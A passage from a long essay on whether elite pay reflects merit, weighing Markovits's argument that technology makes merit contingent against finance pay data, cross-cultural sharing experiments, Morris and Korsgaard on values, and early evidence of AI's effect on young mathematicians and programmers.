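| 1909–1933 | more than 50% higher | similar at first, about 50% higher from the mid-1920s |
| 1950–1980 | similar | similar |
| 1980–1990 | rising | similar |
| mid-1990s–2006 | back to the levels of around 1930 | about 50% higher by 2006 |

Financial markets grew a lot between 1945 and 1980, and firms handled the growth by hiring proportionately more workers, without making the industry more skilled. After 1980 they hired highly educated people instead. In one survey, about three-quarters of the rise in finance's relative pay between 1980 and 2005 came from a change in the mix of occupations. The survey did not record the full pay of the highest earners, so it probably understates how much pay rose within occupations at the top. This evidence fits Markovits's account reasonably well.

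Education explains less of the pay than his story suggests, though. The share of workers with more than a high school education was always higher in finance than elsewhere, by between 12 and 20 percentage points. Average pay varied far more, from 3% above the rest of the private sector to 72% above it. Executives' pay varied more still. In 1966–75 top executives at large financial firms earned 24% less than those at other large firms, and in 1995–2005 they earned about 2.7 times as much. (The earlier figure rests on only a handful of financial companies.)

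Philippon and Reshef also found that the demand for skill was more closely linked to regulation than to computers. Laws passed in the 1930s separated ordinary banking from investment banking and capped interest rates, and other rules limited where banks could open branches. Skilled workers left finance after the 1930s laws passed and came back as Congress and the states removed these restrictions in the 1980s and 1990s. Computers cannot be the whole explanation, because the finance industry of the 1920s had none and looked much like that of the 1990s.

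Markovits could reply that he counts legal techniques, management methods and even social norms as technologies, so deregulation might qualify. But the word then covers almost any change in how people organise work, and his argument becomes one about institutions rather than technology. The 1920s are also awkward for him because finance had already become a highly paid and well-educated industry by then without meritocratic schooling. Elite universities did not open their admissions to academic competition until the 1950s and 1960s.

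### Does innovation follow skill?

Economists call a change in technology skill-biased when it makes educated workers more productive relative to other workers. Gordon points out in *Guiding Innovation's Hand* that "skilled" here means only educated. On the conventional view, such changes come from outside the economy, and families respond by buying more education. In *The Meritocracy Trap*, a lecture with the same title as the book, Markovits (2019) argued that concentrated training also leads people to invent things that make the training more valuable.

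The idea draws on a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which firms choose what kind of tools to develop. A tool for skilled workers earns its inventor more when there are more skilled workers to use it, so firms do more research on such tools as the supply of skilled workers grows.

The British research on graduates used the formula

pay ratio = t × (G/S)^(−1/e)

where e measures how easily employers can swap graduates (G) for school leavers (S). There t, the graduates' relative productivity, was simply a fact about the period. In a simple version of Acemoglu's model, t itself depends on the number of graduates. Once inventors have had time to respond,

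t = c × (G/S)^((e−1)²/e)

where c is a constant. Putting this into the first formula gives

pay ratio = c × (G/S)^(e−2)

Suppose the number of graduates per school leaver doubles. If e is 2.5, graduates' relative pay first falls by 24% because they are less scarce, then new tools raise it to 41% above its starting level. If e is 1.5, relative pay first falls by 37%, and after the new tools arrive it is still 29% below its starting level.

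So in this version a larger supply of graduates raises their relative pay only if e is above 2. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy's well-known 1992 estimate for the United States was about 1.4. In other versions the threshold is lower, because each discovery makes further discoveries of the same kind easier. The effect Markovits needs is therefore possible, but the model does not guarantee it.

Another difficulty is that inventors in Acemoglu's model favour large groups of workers, because they offer bigger markets. Graduates are a large group, but Markovits's elite of financiers, consultants, executives, corporate lawyers and specialist doctors has only about a million members. An inventor would have done better to design tools for loan officers. Markovits can answer that elite workers often did the inventing themselves. Financiers created the derivatives that made traders valuable, and lawyers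 devised the takeover methods that made top takeover lawyers valuable. This is plausible, but it is a different mechanism from Acemoglu's and is supported only by examples.

High pay can also encourage inventions that hurt the people who earn it. The hand-loom weavers' good wages helped make the power loom profitable. If invention responds to economic conditions, bankers' high pay should encourage people to find ways to do without bankers.

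### Who chose the event?

Bruenig treats technology as something that affects workers but isn't shaped by them. If Markovits is right, what counts as merit still depends on technology, but technology also depends partly on who received the best training.

The change matters for desert. If runners sat on the committee that chose a running race over a swimming contest, the swimmers would have more reason to complain than if the town had tossed a coin. But their complaint would still be weak if the town needed runners. So whether the financiers' influence over technology weakens their claim to high pay depends on whether their methods serve other people better than the old ones did.

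Most of today's financiers were not on the committee either. A graduate who joined a bank in 2005 had no part in inventing derivatives. The demand for her abilities already existed, as it did for a boy who learned to weave in 1790.

If people can influence which technologies develop, governments can too. Gordon's example is the American payroll tax, which applies only up to a certain level of earnings, so employing one person at $1 million costs less than employing ten at $100,000. Markovits would change the tax and spread good education more widely, hoping that inventors would then design more tools for mid-skilled workers.

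### Two measures of productivity

In March 2020 the LPE Project, a group that studies law and political economy, published a debate about the book on its blog. Markovits's contribution, *Are We Prisoners of Technological Fate?*, sets out two ways to measure what a worker produces.

The conventional measure of a worker's contribution is her marginal product, which assumes that everyone else carries on as before when she leaves. Markovits prefers to ask how much output would fall if she left and everyone else reorganised their work in the best way.

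Suppose an economy produces 200 with its elite. If the elite leaves and nobody changes how they work, output drops to 80, because the remaining workers have tools designed for someone else to direct. The conventional measure of the elite's contribution is this drop of 120, and a meritocrat who wants income to match contribution may think the elite deserves 60% of total output. Now suppose the remaining workers bring back loan officers and middle managers, develop better tools for them, and get output back to 200. Markovits compares the original economy with this reorganized one, so by his measure the elite contributes nothing.

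The two measures can also differ by less. If reorganisation brings output back only to 170, the elite contributes 30. It would then have some claim to reward, but a quarter as large as under the conventional measure.

Part of the difference comes from the period considered. If every mortgage trader resigned tonight, lenders would have trouble selling loans for months, but within ten years banks could train a new generation of loan officers. Few people would say that someone's contribution is large today and zero a decade later, so a defender of either measure has to explain why its period is the right one.

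Markovits's measure also implies that hand-loom weavers, too, contributed almost nothing in 1834, because mills would have replaced their cloth within a few years if every weaver had stopped work. He might not welcome this result. The case of the two lifeguards, either of whom could have saved the swimmer alone, is an objection to this measure as well as to marginal product.

The comparison also depends on what the elite would do in the other world. If they disappeared, everyone else would have to produce the 200 with fewer people. It seems fairer to imagine the elite working as ordinary loan officers and managers. Suppose they would produce 10 of the 200 in those jobs, so that their contribution is 10 rather than nothing. Markovits could accept this correction and keep most of his conclusion, since a contribution of 10 justifies ordinary pay but not a fortune.

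A more serious problem is that desert belongs to individuals, and no single trader could bring back the loan officers by resigning. A trader can say that she took the economy as she found it and made it produce more. Markovits's measure makes sense mainly for whole groups, and a judgment about a group does not automatically apply to each of its members.

### Would output be any lower?

Markovits concludes that elite productivity is "an artifact of inequality" and that merit is a sham. This conclusion depends on total output being no higher today than it would be in a more equal economy with different technology. In the example, he has to assume that output returns to 200.

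He argues for something like it by comparing elite training with oil. Countries rich in natural resources often grow slowly, partly because the owners of land and minerals gain too much power and neglect everyone else's education. He believes that concentrating skill in a small elite has similar effects in the United States, including slower growth. But he grants that not every country with oil suffers from this resource curse, and an analogy cannot show that the United States does. Growth also slowed after the early 1970s in France and Germany, where the richest 1% take a much smaller share of income than in the United States.

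Mortgage lending offers more direct evidence. Jiang, Lee and Maingi (2026), in *Credit Without Proximity*, linked American mortgage applications to the loan officers who handled them and to how the loans later performed. Officers who worked near the borrower rejected fewer applicants than remote officers did, yet their borrowers defaulted less often on home-purchase loans and about equally often on refinancing loans. Standard data such as credit scores predicted local officers' decisions less well than remote officers' decisions, which suggests that local officers had learned things the forms left out. Local officers made the most difference for applicants who looked risky on paper. The economists also checked whether safer borrowers were simply choosing local officers, and found no sign of it.

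They then modeled what would happen if technology made remote officers faster but no better informed. Lenders would employ fewer local officers because remote ones would be cheaper. Lenders would also reject more applicants who would have repaid and approve more who would not. Borrowers would typically save no more than about $25 a month in interest.

This result helps Markovits's argument because it shows how lenders could choose a technology that makes lending worse. But it depends partly on the assumption that the new technology improves speed and not information. The study also compares two kinds of loan officer in today's market, not loan officers with Wall Street traders.

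Securitisation also has drawbacks. In *Mortgage Origination and the Rise of Securitization*, Pitchford and Snyder (2013) cite findings that securitised mortgages default more often than those the original lender keeps. Their model shows how selling loans can weaken a lender's incentive to check borrowers carefully. Judging whether output is lower as a result would require weighing these drawbacks against any benefits, such as cheaper credit and a wider spread of risk. Philippon and Reshef say they cannot provide evidence on whether jobs in finance are socially productive.

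The premise is therefore believable for parts of finance, but nobody has shown it for the economy as a whole. It is harder to believe about some other members of the elite, such as cardiologists, who Markovits notes once earned four times as much as nurses and now earn nearly eight times as much. A hospital could give nurses more responsibility, but without cardiologists it probably would not save as many patients, however well the staff reorganised. Markovits's alternative is also hypothetical. It is an economy with all the improvements that people would have made to mid-century methods, rather than the actual economy of 1955, which was much poorer than today's. Nobody can measure the results of those improvements, because people never made them.

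If the premise were true, it would refute the most common defence of elite incomes, that everyone gains from the extra output. The elite would still be skilled. Suppose a hospital can cure the same number of patients with three star surgeons or twelve good ones. If it chooses the stars, it cannot justify their pay by saying that it cures more people. But the stars still operate well, and their patients still have reason to thank them. Markovits's argument would weaken the case for arranging work so that a few people do most of what matters.

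A simpler meritocratic reason to doubt that this elite deserves its position is that the competition is unfair. The most expensive American private schools spend about $75,000 a year on each pupil, compared with roughly $15,000 at an average public school. Markovits imagines investing the difference between what a typical family in the top 1% and a typical middle-class family spend on a child's education, and leaving the proceeds to the child. He estimates the inheritance at more than $15 million, though in his 2019 lecture he put it at about $10 million. Either amount makes it hard to deny that family background decides who can compete. This objection holds whatever technology an economy uses, and whether or not elite workers are as productive as they seem.

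### Capital and control

Some of Markovits's critics on the left deny that elite workers are so productive. Hart and Steinbaum, in *Liberate the Meritocrats—From Their Bosses*, argue that lawyers and bankers owe their pay to connections, the marks of elite status and the ability to work 14-hour days for even richer capitalists. They write that it would be "a strange coincidence" if a system that hands down class position also produced the most productive workers.

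That objection is weaker than it sounds, because spending heavily on a child's education fairly reliably makes the child more capable. But some of the work may need less ability than the recruits have. Gottlieb, writing about students who went to Wall Street in the 1980s, quotes a young Merrill Lynch analyst who worked 90-hour weeks as saying, "It doesn't take any great brainpower to do this. It just takes stamina." One analyst's account is weak evidence, and designing a derivative is harder than preparing merger documents. Still, if banks mainly want stamina, they are not paying for the rare skills that Markovits describes.

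For the very richest, Hart and Steinbaum emphasise control. They follow the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that top managers are paid so well because they have the power to claim a share of what the firm earns, including money that would otherwise go to its owners. In private equity the managers and the owners are often the same people.

In *Are the Rich Rentiers or Superordinate Workers*, Markovits argues that the shift of income from labour to capital is much too small to account for the rise in top incomes. Between 1970 and 2012, the share of American income going to the richest 1% rose by about 10 percentage points. Over roughly the same period, about 8% of national income moved from labour to capital. The top 1% own around a third of the capital, so they gained about 2.5 points from the shift, which leaves three-quarters of the increase unexplained.

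The calculation depends on how people classify income. Tax returns may record a manager's pay as income from labour even if she gets it by controlling a company. Gordon thinks Markovits's explanation works better for professionals than for executives, whose pay he regards as income from capital. A chief executive who is 1% better than average might be worth $1 million to investors in one company and $100 million in another. The difference depends on the size of the company, competition, the law and how much money is available to invest worldwide.

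Philippon and Reshef's results give this idea limited support. Finance executives' pay premium over other executives reached 250%, and differences in firm size explain about a fifth of it.

In *Labor vs Capital*, a later exchange with Markovits, Hart and Steinbaum again pointed to corporate power. Markovits replied that critics like them implicitly accept the conventional measure of productivity, so they can object to high incomes only by disputing the facts. He has a point, because a critic who says that bankers are paid more than their marginal product has no complaint against a banker who is not. But the facts matter to the contingency argument, because if top incomes come mostly from power over companies, new technology might change which skills employers want without changing those incomes much.

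### How much of the pay is rent?

If much of the high pay in finance is economic rent, meritocrats can object to it by their own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several modern kinds of rent. Executives may gain control over their own pay, or be paid more because of luck. Hedge funds may profit from technical flaws in markets without producing anything useful. Most economists object to rent because it is inefficient, but meritocrats also consider it unjust.

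The 2009 version of *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (Philippon and Reshef) estimated that rents made up 30% to 50% of the recent pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector. The 2012 version looks more closely at risk. Pay in finance had become less predictable, and more of it came late in a career. Suppose a graduate earns $100,000 in another industry and a similar graduate earns $150,000 in a bank. On the 2012 estimates, risk accounts for about half of the extra $50,000. Feinberg could regard that half as compensation for a burden, though few people would sympathize with the banker as much as with the garbage collector in Feinberg's example. The other $25,000 may be rent, or it may reflect abilities or working conditions missing from the data.

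How much of a salary is rent also depends on which alternative jobs one considers. Suppose a bank must pay a trader $1 million to keep her because a rival would pay her the same. If every bank paid less, she might still prefer trading to teaching physics until her pay fell to $150,000. For the economy as a whole, then, $850,000 of her salary is rent, even if she earns her own bank more than $1 million.

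Mulligan and other meritocrats who want to remove such rents could therefore support much the same policy as Markovits without deciding whether merit is a sham. In principle, a government can tax a trader's rent without discouraging useful work, because she would do the job anyway. In practice, it cannot observe the lowest salary she would accept, so it would have to tax her at the same rate as a surgeon with the same income, who might then work less.

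## Sharing experiments with children and adults across societies

Most people who argue about bankers' pay disagree about whose work is better but agree that better work should earn more. Pojman thought that every known culture has some such idea. If he was right, technology may change what counts as merit without changing the principle that merit should be rewarded. Psychologists and economists have looked for this principle by giving people something to divide between two workers.

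### Preschool children

In 2012, Nicolas Baumard, Olivier Mascaro and Coralie Chevallier reported experiments in which 195 three- and four-year-olds had to reward two characters, one of whom had worked harder. When the children could not divide the reward equally, even three-year-olds tended to give the bigger portion to the harder worker. Their preference for equality had hidden this sense of merit. When adults ask preschoolers how to share things, the children usually say that everyone should get the same, so psychologists had tended to think that children learn to reward merit only at school age.

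In *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others*, Kanngiesser and Warneken (2012) tested whether children would share according to merit when this meant keeping less for themselves. A child and a puppet collected coins, which the experimenters later exchanged for stickers. Three- and five-year-olds kept fewer stickers when they had collected fewer coins than the puppet. But few gave away more than half, even when the puppet had done more of the work.

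Children can reward merit at three but may still prefer equal shares at ten. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes Norwegian experiments in which most fifth-graders divided earnings equally whatever the workers had done. Rewarding performance became the majority view only from the seventh grade. The change might come from brain development, Norwegian culture or years of getting marks at school.

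### Americans and Norwegians

The best-known experiment with adults is by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*. They hired 1,334 people online to do small tasks and paired them, assigning $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. They then asked 2,000 members of the public, half in the United States and half in Norway, to act as spectators. Each spectator could change the division for one real pair.

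Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6. Others learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery again decided who got the money, but sharing took two dollars from the winner for every dollar it gave the other worker.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally after a lottery, when sharing was wasteful | 58.1% | 76.0% |
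| Split equally when one worker was more productive | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |

In the last three rows, meritocrats are defined as people who accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Libertarians accept both kinds, and egalitarians accept neither. Each spectator made only one decision, so the economists could not classify individuals and instead estimated the share of meritocrats by comparing groups. If 80% of one group favoured the more productive worker and 45% of another favoured the lottery winner, the estimate would be 35%.

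Americans and Norwegians live under very different tax and welfare systems, yet about the same share of each were meritocrats. The two countries differed mainly in their shares of libertarians, who were more than twice as common among Americans, and egalitarians, who were more than twice as common among Norwegians. In both countries, spectators cared much more about why one worker had the money than about whether sharing it was wasteful. This is some evidence against the view that people accept unequal pay mainly because it makes everyone richer.

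The experiment does not show why the spectators thought the better worker deserved the money. They knew who had produced more, but not how much more, or whether the reason was effort or ability. Spectators who believed in rewarding effort and spectators who believed in rewarding contribution could both have given her more.

### Output and price

In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues write out the three views for a case in which luck affects the price of what people make. Suppose two workers produce the amounts a₁ and a₂ and sell them at the prices p₁ and p₂, which neither controls. Together they earn X. The first worker's fair share is then

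egalitarian: X/2

meritocratic: X × a₁/(a₁ + a₂)

libertarian: p₁ × a₁

If the first worker makes 20 pieces that sell for $1 each and the second makes 10 that sell for $4 each, they earn $60 between them. The egalitarian gives them $30 each. The meritocrat gives the first worker $40 and the second $20, because the first made twice as many pieces. The libertarian leaves each with what they earned, $20 for the first and $40 for the second.

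Technology often works through p. A hand-loom weaver who wove as much in 1834 as in 1797 had the same a but a much lower p, so a meritocrat of this kind would say that he deserved as much as before, relative to other weavers. Someone who follows David Miller in measuring a contribution by what buyers would pay for it would pay the two workers in a way much closer to the libertarian's, though for a different reason. So people who call themselves meritocrats can take opposite sides in the dispute about technology. The spectators in America and Norway did not have to choose between these views, because they heard only who was more productive.

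### Sixty countries

In 2018 the Norwegian group repeated the experiment with the polling company Gallup, using more than 65,000 spectators in 60 countries that hold about 80% of the world's population. The results appeared in September 2026 as *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden). On average, the spectators accepted much more inequality when it came from performance than from luck. The source of the inequality again mattered more than the cost of sharing.

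Countries differed widely, though. Norwegians left the least inequality between the workers and the Chinese left the most, according to *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Science Norway's news report on the study. Meritocrats were common in rich Western countries and scarce in China, India and many poorer countries. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists, told the reporter that he considers meritocracy a Western idea.

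His conclusion depends on the special definition of a meritocrat. Few Chinese spectators counted as meritocrats because many of them let the lottery winner keep the money. But the libertarian view was most common in China and India, and libertarians also let the better worker keep what she earned. Countries disagreed mainly about whether *only* better work justifies having more, so that somebody should correct the results of luck. They disagreed less about whether a better worker may have more, though people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted less inequality based on performance than people inside it did.

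The experiment found few meritocrats in China, which is surprising given the country's history of imperial examinations, although those examinations allocated government office rather than money. People in different places may also understand "luck" differently. Tungodden points out that in some cultures people believe everything that happens has a meaning, so they might not see a lottery result as arbitrary.

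In a follow-up, adults in Norway and Shanghai divided rewards between children as young as five. Adults in both places accepted more inequality when one child had done better, but this mattered more to the Norwegians, according to *Fair or Unfair?*, an article from NHH, the economists' business school. People in Shanghai believed more strongly that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those who believed this more strongly allowed more inequality.

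The share of meritocrats rises with national income. The correlation is 0.62, so income is associated with a little under 40% of the variation between countries. Almås and colleagues offer two explanations. People who live under institutions that reward performance may come to see them as fair, or people who already believe in rewarding performance may build such institutions, which then help the economy grow. Rich countries also tend to be more democratic and more individualistic. A single survey cannot separate these factors from the effects of technology.

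A few studies come closer to showing causes. A study of a randomised education programme for young women in Kenya found some evidence that doing better at school made them more meritocratic. Another study found that people who had been unemployed became less willing to accept that others had earned what they had. If unemployment can change someone's view, the principle is not fixed in early childhood, even if it appears early.

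### Sweets in Germany, Namibia and Kenya

Spectators in a Gallup poll use money and live under governments. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, by Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015), compared children from communities with more varied ways of life. They tested 56 German children, 45 Hai||om children in Namibia and 54 Samburu children in Kenya, all aged 4 to 11. The Hai||om gather much of their food in the bush, and adults discourage anyone from accumulating wealth. The Samburu keep livestock, and the elders hold most of the property and make most of the decisions.

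Two children who knew each other used magnets on sticks to fish cubes out of tanks. The psychologists rigged the game so that one child caught nine cubes and the other caught three. They then left the pair alone with a tube of 12 sweets, one for each cube.

In the typical German pair, the child with nine cubes got nine sweets, exactly in proportion. In the typical Hai||om pair, that child got seven. Hai||om children favoured the better fisher about as often as German children did (in 68% of pairs, compared with 63%), but by much less. Among the Samburu, the better fisher got more than half the sweets in only 46% of pairs, no more often than expected by chance.

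The psychologists also handed out piles of nine and three cubes without any fishing. In all three places, the children then most often split the sweets equally, so the German and Hai||om children had been responding to the catch and not just to the size of the piles.

Samburu children divided the sweets very unequally even when both had caught six cubes, and sometimes one child took all 12. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that children whose elders decide everything have had little practice at dividing things themselves, so it would be a mistake to read these results as a rival theory of justice. The Hai||om children are better evidence against a universal rule of proportion, because they gave more to the child with the bigger catch, but much less than the three-to-one split that proportion would require.

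But each group came from one small community, or one suburb in the German case, so we can't tell whether the difference came from how people got their food, their schooling or something local. The psychologists propose that sharing in proportion to merit suits large societies, where two people may never meet again and have to settle up at once. Neighbours who share all their lives can even things out later. On that view, the Hai||om might care about merit as much as Germans do, but reward it over years rather than each time they divide sweets.

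Counting may matter too. Jara-Ettinger, Kidd and colleagues (2015) state their finding in the title, *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks when they learn to count*. A child who cannot count can still see that one pile is bigger, but would struggle to give three times as much for three times the work.

The German children gave three times as many sweets to a child who had done nothing special. That child caught more cubes because their tank held more that the magnet could lift all the way out. The German children did not know this, and they were as fair as they could be with the information they had. But the result is much like paying the woman with two power looms more than twice what the hand weaver gets.

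### Effort that a lottery caused

Andre (2025), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, did give American observers this kind of information. Workers could do as many tasks as they liked for a piece rate, which a fair lottery set high for some and low for others. Those with the high rate did roughly three times as many tasks. Observers then decided how much money each worker in a pair deserved.

Suppose Carla drew the high rate and did 30 tasks, while Dan drew the low rate and did 10. An observer who splits the money in proportion to tasks completed will give Carla three-quarters of it. Another observer might decide that Dan would probably also have done 30 tasks at Carla's rate, and give them half each.

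For comparison, other workers chose how many tasks to do before they knew their rates, and all had the same chance of a high one. If one of them did 30 tasks and another did 10, the lottery's result could not explain the difference. Observers rewarded effort in the same way in both cases. Andre calls their judgements shallow because they ignored how circumstances had shaped the workers' choices. Some observers thought it right to reward what people had actually done. Others understood that the rates had affected the workers, but made no correction because nobody could be sure what Dan would have done at a different rate.

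Like a high piece rate, a skill that technology favours brings in more money for each hour of work and so gives people a reason to work more hours. A strong boy in rural Bangladesh has good reason to leave school for the fields, and a boy in a rich country who is good with numbers has good reason to study for another ten years. Thirty years later, people may admire the second boy for studying so long and feel that he has earned his salary. They would be rewarding effort, as they intend, but some of that effort was a response to what the economy paid for his talent.

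This makes it harder to defend meritocracy by appealing to effort instead of talent. Andre's workers clearly illustrate Rawls's point that effort depends partly on luck, since the lottery was the only difference between them.

The comparison is limited because Andre's high rate was arbitrary, whereas a high wage often means that other people badly want the work. A meritocrat who rewards contribution can defend the high wage on that basis, without asking how hard Dan would have tried. The observers also may not have made a mistake. In the plan for a further experiment, Andre considered whether observers wanted to compensate workers for the burden of the work, which is close to Feinberg's view of income. Whatever her reason, Carla put up with 30 tedious tasks, compared with Dan's 10.

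### Morris on energy and equality

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris offers a much bolder explanation of why ideas of fairness differ. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that a society's values depend largely on how its people capture energy, which includes food and raw materials as well as fuel.

Foragers live in small bands, move often and can store little. Sharing protects them when a hunt fails, and people can walk away from anyone who tries to give orders. Morris finds that they mostly disapprove of political and economic inequality. Farming can feed many more people, but the larger societies this made possible needed someone to organise labour, collect taxes and defend land. Groups that accepted kings, landlords and the authority of husbands outgrew groups that didn't, so farmers generally came to think hierarchy was right. Fossil fuels then made huge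 markets possible, and these worked best where people could move, trade and choose their jobs freely. People in industrial societies tend to reject political inequality and inequality between the sexes, but tolerate a fair amount of inequality in wealth.

Morris's summary is that "each age gets the thought it needs". In his account, societies compete, and those whose values don't suit their fuel lose ground or copy their neighbours, so nobody has to work out which values fit.

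If he is right, the belief that careers should be open to talent belongs to the age of coal and oil, and a shift to another source of energy might end it. This is a version of the most ambitious conclusion a critic could draw from the contingency argument, and it resembles the history that Young's narrator tells.

The experiments fit Morris's theory loosely. The Hai||om shared most equally, and the Germans accepted a three-to-one split when one child had produced more. But Americans were twice as likely as Norwegians to let luck decide, although both countries have used fossil fuels for well over a century. China burns more coal than any other country and has few meritocrats. Morris could say that values take time to catch up with technology, and the plough's lasting influence on ideas about women's work supports this. But unless he can say how long it takes, almost any result would fit his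 theory.

Some foragers do not fit well either. On the Pacific coast of North America, people who lived on rich salmon runs had hereditary nobles and slaves, although they planted few crops. The important factor there seems to have been that a family could control a good fishing site. Imperial China, where nearly everyone farmed, opened high office to talent, at least in principle.

Foragers who share equally can still recognise merit. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported in 1969 that when a !Kung hunter in the Kalahari killed a large animal, others would complain about how thin it was. They knew who the good hunters were, and joked at their expense to keep success from making them arrogant or raising their rank.

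### Korsgaard's reply

Morris recalls working in a Greek village in 1982, where he met an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. Someone asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks his answer made sense to people with a farming society's values.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose reply appears in the same book, distinguishes the values people hold, which she calls *positive values*, from the values they ought to hold, which she calls *real moral values*. Morris's evidence is about positive values. It may explain why the old man saw nothing wrong, but it does not settle whether he was treating his wife badly.

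Korsgaard also argues that Morris's explanation needs the distinction. Values can hold a society together only if people think they are more than a means of holding it together. A peasant who believes God wants him to obey his landlord will probably go on obeying when nobody is looking. If he came to believe that obedience was merely a habit that suits agriculture, he might start to ask who benefits from it. People who hold a value think they are right about something, and they can be wrong, especially when those in power have an interest in misleading them.

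Morris replies that he doubts there are real moral values of the kind Korsgaard has in mind. He thinks evolution gave all humans some broad concerns, such as fairness and avoiding harm, and that people in each age interpret them as their circumstances require. This is a respectable position in philosophy, but the history of energy doesn't establish it. Farmers in many places accepted slavery, and someone can agree with everything Morris says about why they did while still believing that slavery wronged the slaves even then.

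### From the cause of a belief to its truth

Suppose a woman believes it is three o'clock because her clock shows that time, and then learns that the clock stopped last night. She has lost her reason for the belief, but it may still be three o'clock. Learning where a belief came from can remove support for it without showing that it is false.

Explaining what caused a belief doesn't always give us a reason to doubt it. If Amazonian children begin to share in proportion because they have learned to count, a cultural technique caused their new idea of fairness, but counting also lets them see that nine is three times three. A critic of merit has to show that the belief in rewarding merit has a different kind of cause, one that would have led people in industrial societies to hold it whether or not it was right. Morris's theory, if true, partly supports this, since competition between societies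 favours beliefs that help societies grow, and a belief can do that without being true.

A critic can't use Morris's theory to discredit reward for merit and then recommend equality, because the theory applies just as well to the preference for equality. If oil explains why many Germans think nine cubes should earn nine sweets, foraging explains why the Hai||om prefer something closer to six each.

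The contingency argument relies on the idea that luck of time and place is a poor reason for one person to have more than another. According to the sixty-country experiment, that idea is most common in rich Western countries, among the people who count as meritocrats. A Chinese spectator who let the lottery winner keep all $6 might see no problem with a programmer's luck in being born in the age of computers. If coming from one kind of economy were enough to refute a belief, it would also refute the objection to luck.

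Defenders of merit sometimes make the opposite mistake, as when Mulligan relies on how widely people find reward for merit just. The experiments partly support him, since performance mattered to people almost everywhere. But wide agreement doesn't make a belief true. Nearly all the Egyptians surveyed about scarce jobs thought men had more right to them than women. Agreement is good evidence when people have reached it independently and in a way likely to lead to the truth. If they agree because they all live in societies that need workers to work harder, their beliefs share a single cause and don't count as independent evidence.

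So a belief in merit needs reasons that would still count for someone who knew its history. Hiring the best surgeon has such a reason, because more patients survive, whether the idea first came from coal-powered industry or from Confucius. The belief that the surgeon deserves ten times a nurse's income is harder to justify if the only argument for it is that it seems obvious.

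## Mathematicians and programmers after AI

The ability to prove theorems or write difficult software once seemed the safest kind of merit. Machines had replaced physical strength, manual dexterity and much clerical judgement, but employers kept paying well for abstract reasoning, though they paid slightly less for it in Sweden and Finland after 2000. In 2026 AI systems began to do this reasoning. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that a large language model can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

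In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. The original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, follows directly from it. According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), the proof is about 17 million lines of code. A computer had checked every line, but nobody yet understood how the proof worked. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the question together around 2050.

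Bruenig observes that AI can do coding tasks for a few dollars that used to earn programmers "tremendous sums of money". In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović lists programmers first among the workers for whom AI is now mostly a substitute.

### What young mathematicians expect

Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, wanted to write to their department about AI and began by surveying their classmates. The survey spread to nearly 60 institutions, and in late October 2026 they published 268 anonymous responses, mostly from graduate students, with some from postdocs. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main figures.

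| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | 70% | 9% |
| Prospects of a tenured job | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be "very happy". More than half of those who use AI in their research dislike doing so. Yet over 60% of the users pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. They mostly fear falling behind others in the race to publish.

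Worried people may have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire and pass it on, so the true shares could be lower. Many who expect to leave may also end up staying. On the other hand, everyone answered before the Riemann proof, so the shares could be higher now.

Some established mathematicians are much happier about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls it "a fantastic tool" for someone at his stage of career, and has used it to prove new theorems, write software and prepare his teaching. *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, suggests that age might matter because senior people can use AI to extend judgement they already have, while beginners lose the easier problems on which they would have developed theirs. It also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which, in 2025, older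 people were generally more anxious about AI, but by 2026 people aged 18 to 34 were the most worried about its effect on work.

If this explanation is right, AI complements the skill of a mathematician born in 1965 and substitutes for the skill of an equally gifted one born in 2000. Technology likewise complemented the skill of boys who learned to weave in 1790 and substituted for the skill of those who learned in 1815.

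### Lower pay and missing hires

When cloth became cheap, manufacturers paid hand-loom weavers less for each piece. An employer of salaried programmers can instead keep paying its current staff and stop hiring. Wage figures would then omit much of the damage, because they don't cover people who were never hired.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the newest American evidence on hiring, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent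 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

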